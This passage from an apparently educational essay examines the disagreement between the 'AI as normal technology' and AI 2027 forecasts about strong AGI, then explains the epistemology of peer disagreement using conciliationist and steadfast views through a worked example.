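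Some of their agreements about the future are less reassuring than they sound. All the authors accept that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it will, because they believe a company can't build such a system in a laboratory and would need slow feedback from the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it more likely than not that it will. By the standard of double crux, tracing the disagreement to these forecasts is a success, but the two sides still need a way to find out which forecast is right.

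The next few years may not do much to settle the disagreement. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all the existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if in late 2029 AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither result would clearly favour one side. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues think developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer.

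Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while you are committed to another. That resembles Fogelin's point about systems of belief, but their dispute with *AI 2027* doesn't seem deep in his sense. Both sides accept measurements as evidence and are working together on measures that would show which future is coming. Until those measures exist, both sides can learn more by developing them than by repeating the argument about history.

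### When an equally competent person still disagrees

Ruth and Owen have shared their evidence about firms, and each thinks the other is as well informed and as good at judging it. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*. Ruth's credence that firms hold back dangerous products without being forced is still 0.2, and Owen's is still 0.7. Machuca describes the two main positions on what they should do. *Conciliationists* think each should move a good way towards the other, perhaps to 0.45, while *steadfasters* think each may keep their view or change it only slightly.

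The main argument for moving is that the disagreement is evidence that somebody has made a mistake, and Ruth has no independent reason to think it was Owen. If they each added up the same long bill and got different totals, she wouldn't assume hers was right. She can't say that Owen must be less reliable because he reached the wrong answer about firms, since they are still trying to find out whether his answer is wrong.

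The main argument for standing firm is that Ruth's credence should depend on what the evidence supports. If she has judged the company records correctly, they don't become weaker evidence because Owen has misjudged them. Steadfasters also point out that Ruth can't avoid relying on her own judgment, since she used it to decide that Owen was her equal. And she knows more about her own thinking than about his, for example whether she was tired or careless when she read the records.

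Owen can say all of this too, so it is hard for Ruth to treat it as a reason to favour herself. Machuca adds that people know their own minds less well than they suppose. They overestimate their abilities, and their judgments can vary for irrelevant reasons, as with judges whose sentences depend on whether their basketball team lost the night before. He says people also seldom know enough about an opponent to tell whether that person is really their equal. For both reasons, he concludes that the prospects for resolving disagreements rationally are rather dim.

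That last difficulty is especially serious in arguments about AI. If Ruth judged people's competence by whether they shared her views on firms and governments, she would never count anyone who disagreed with her as a peer. She needs some other test, such as how well each person predicted past product recalls. Nobody has a comparable record on existential catastrophe, which weakens both the case for moving towards an opponent's estimate and the case for confidence in one's own.

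If Ruth has good grounds to consider Owen her equal, she should probably use something close to 0.45 when she votes on a licensing law, because the vote affects everyone and she may be the one who is wrong. She has more reason to follow her own hunch when she chooses what to investigate next. If she and Owen both worked only from the average, neither would have much reason to look for the hidden accidents she suspects or the quiet recalls he suspects.
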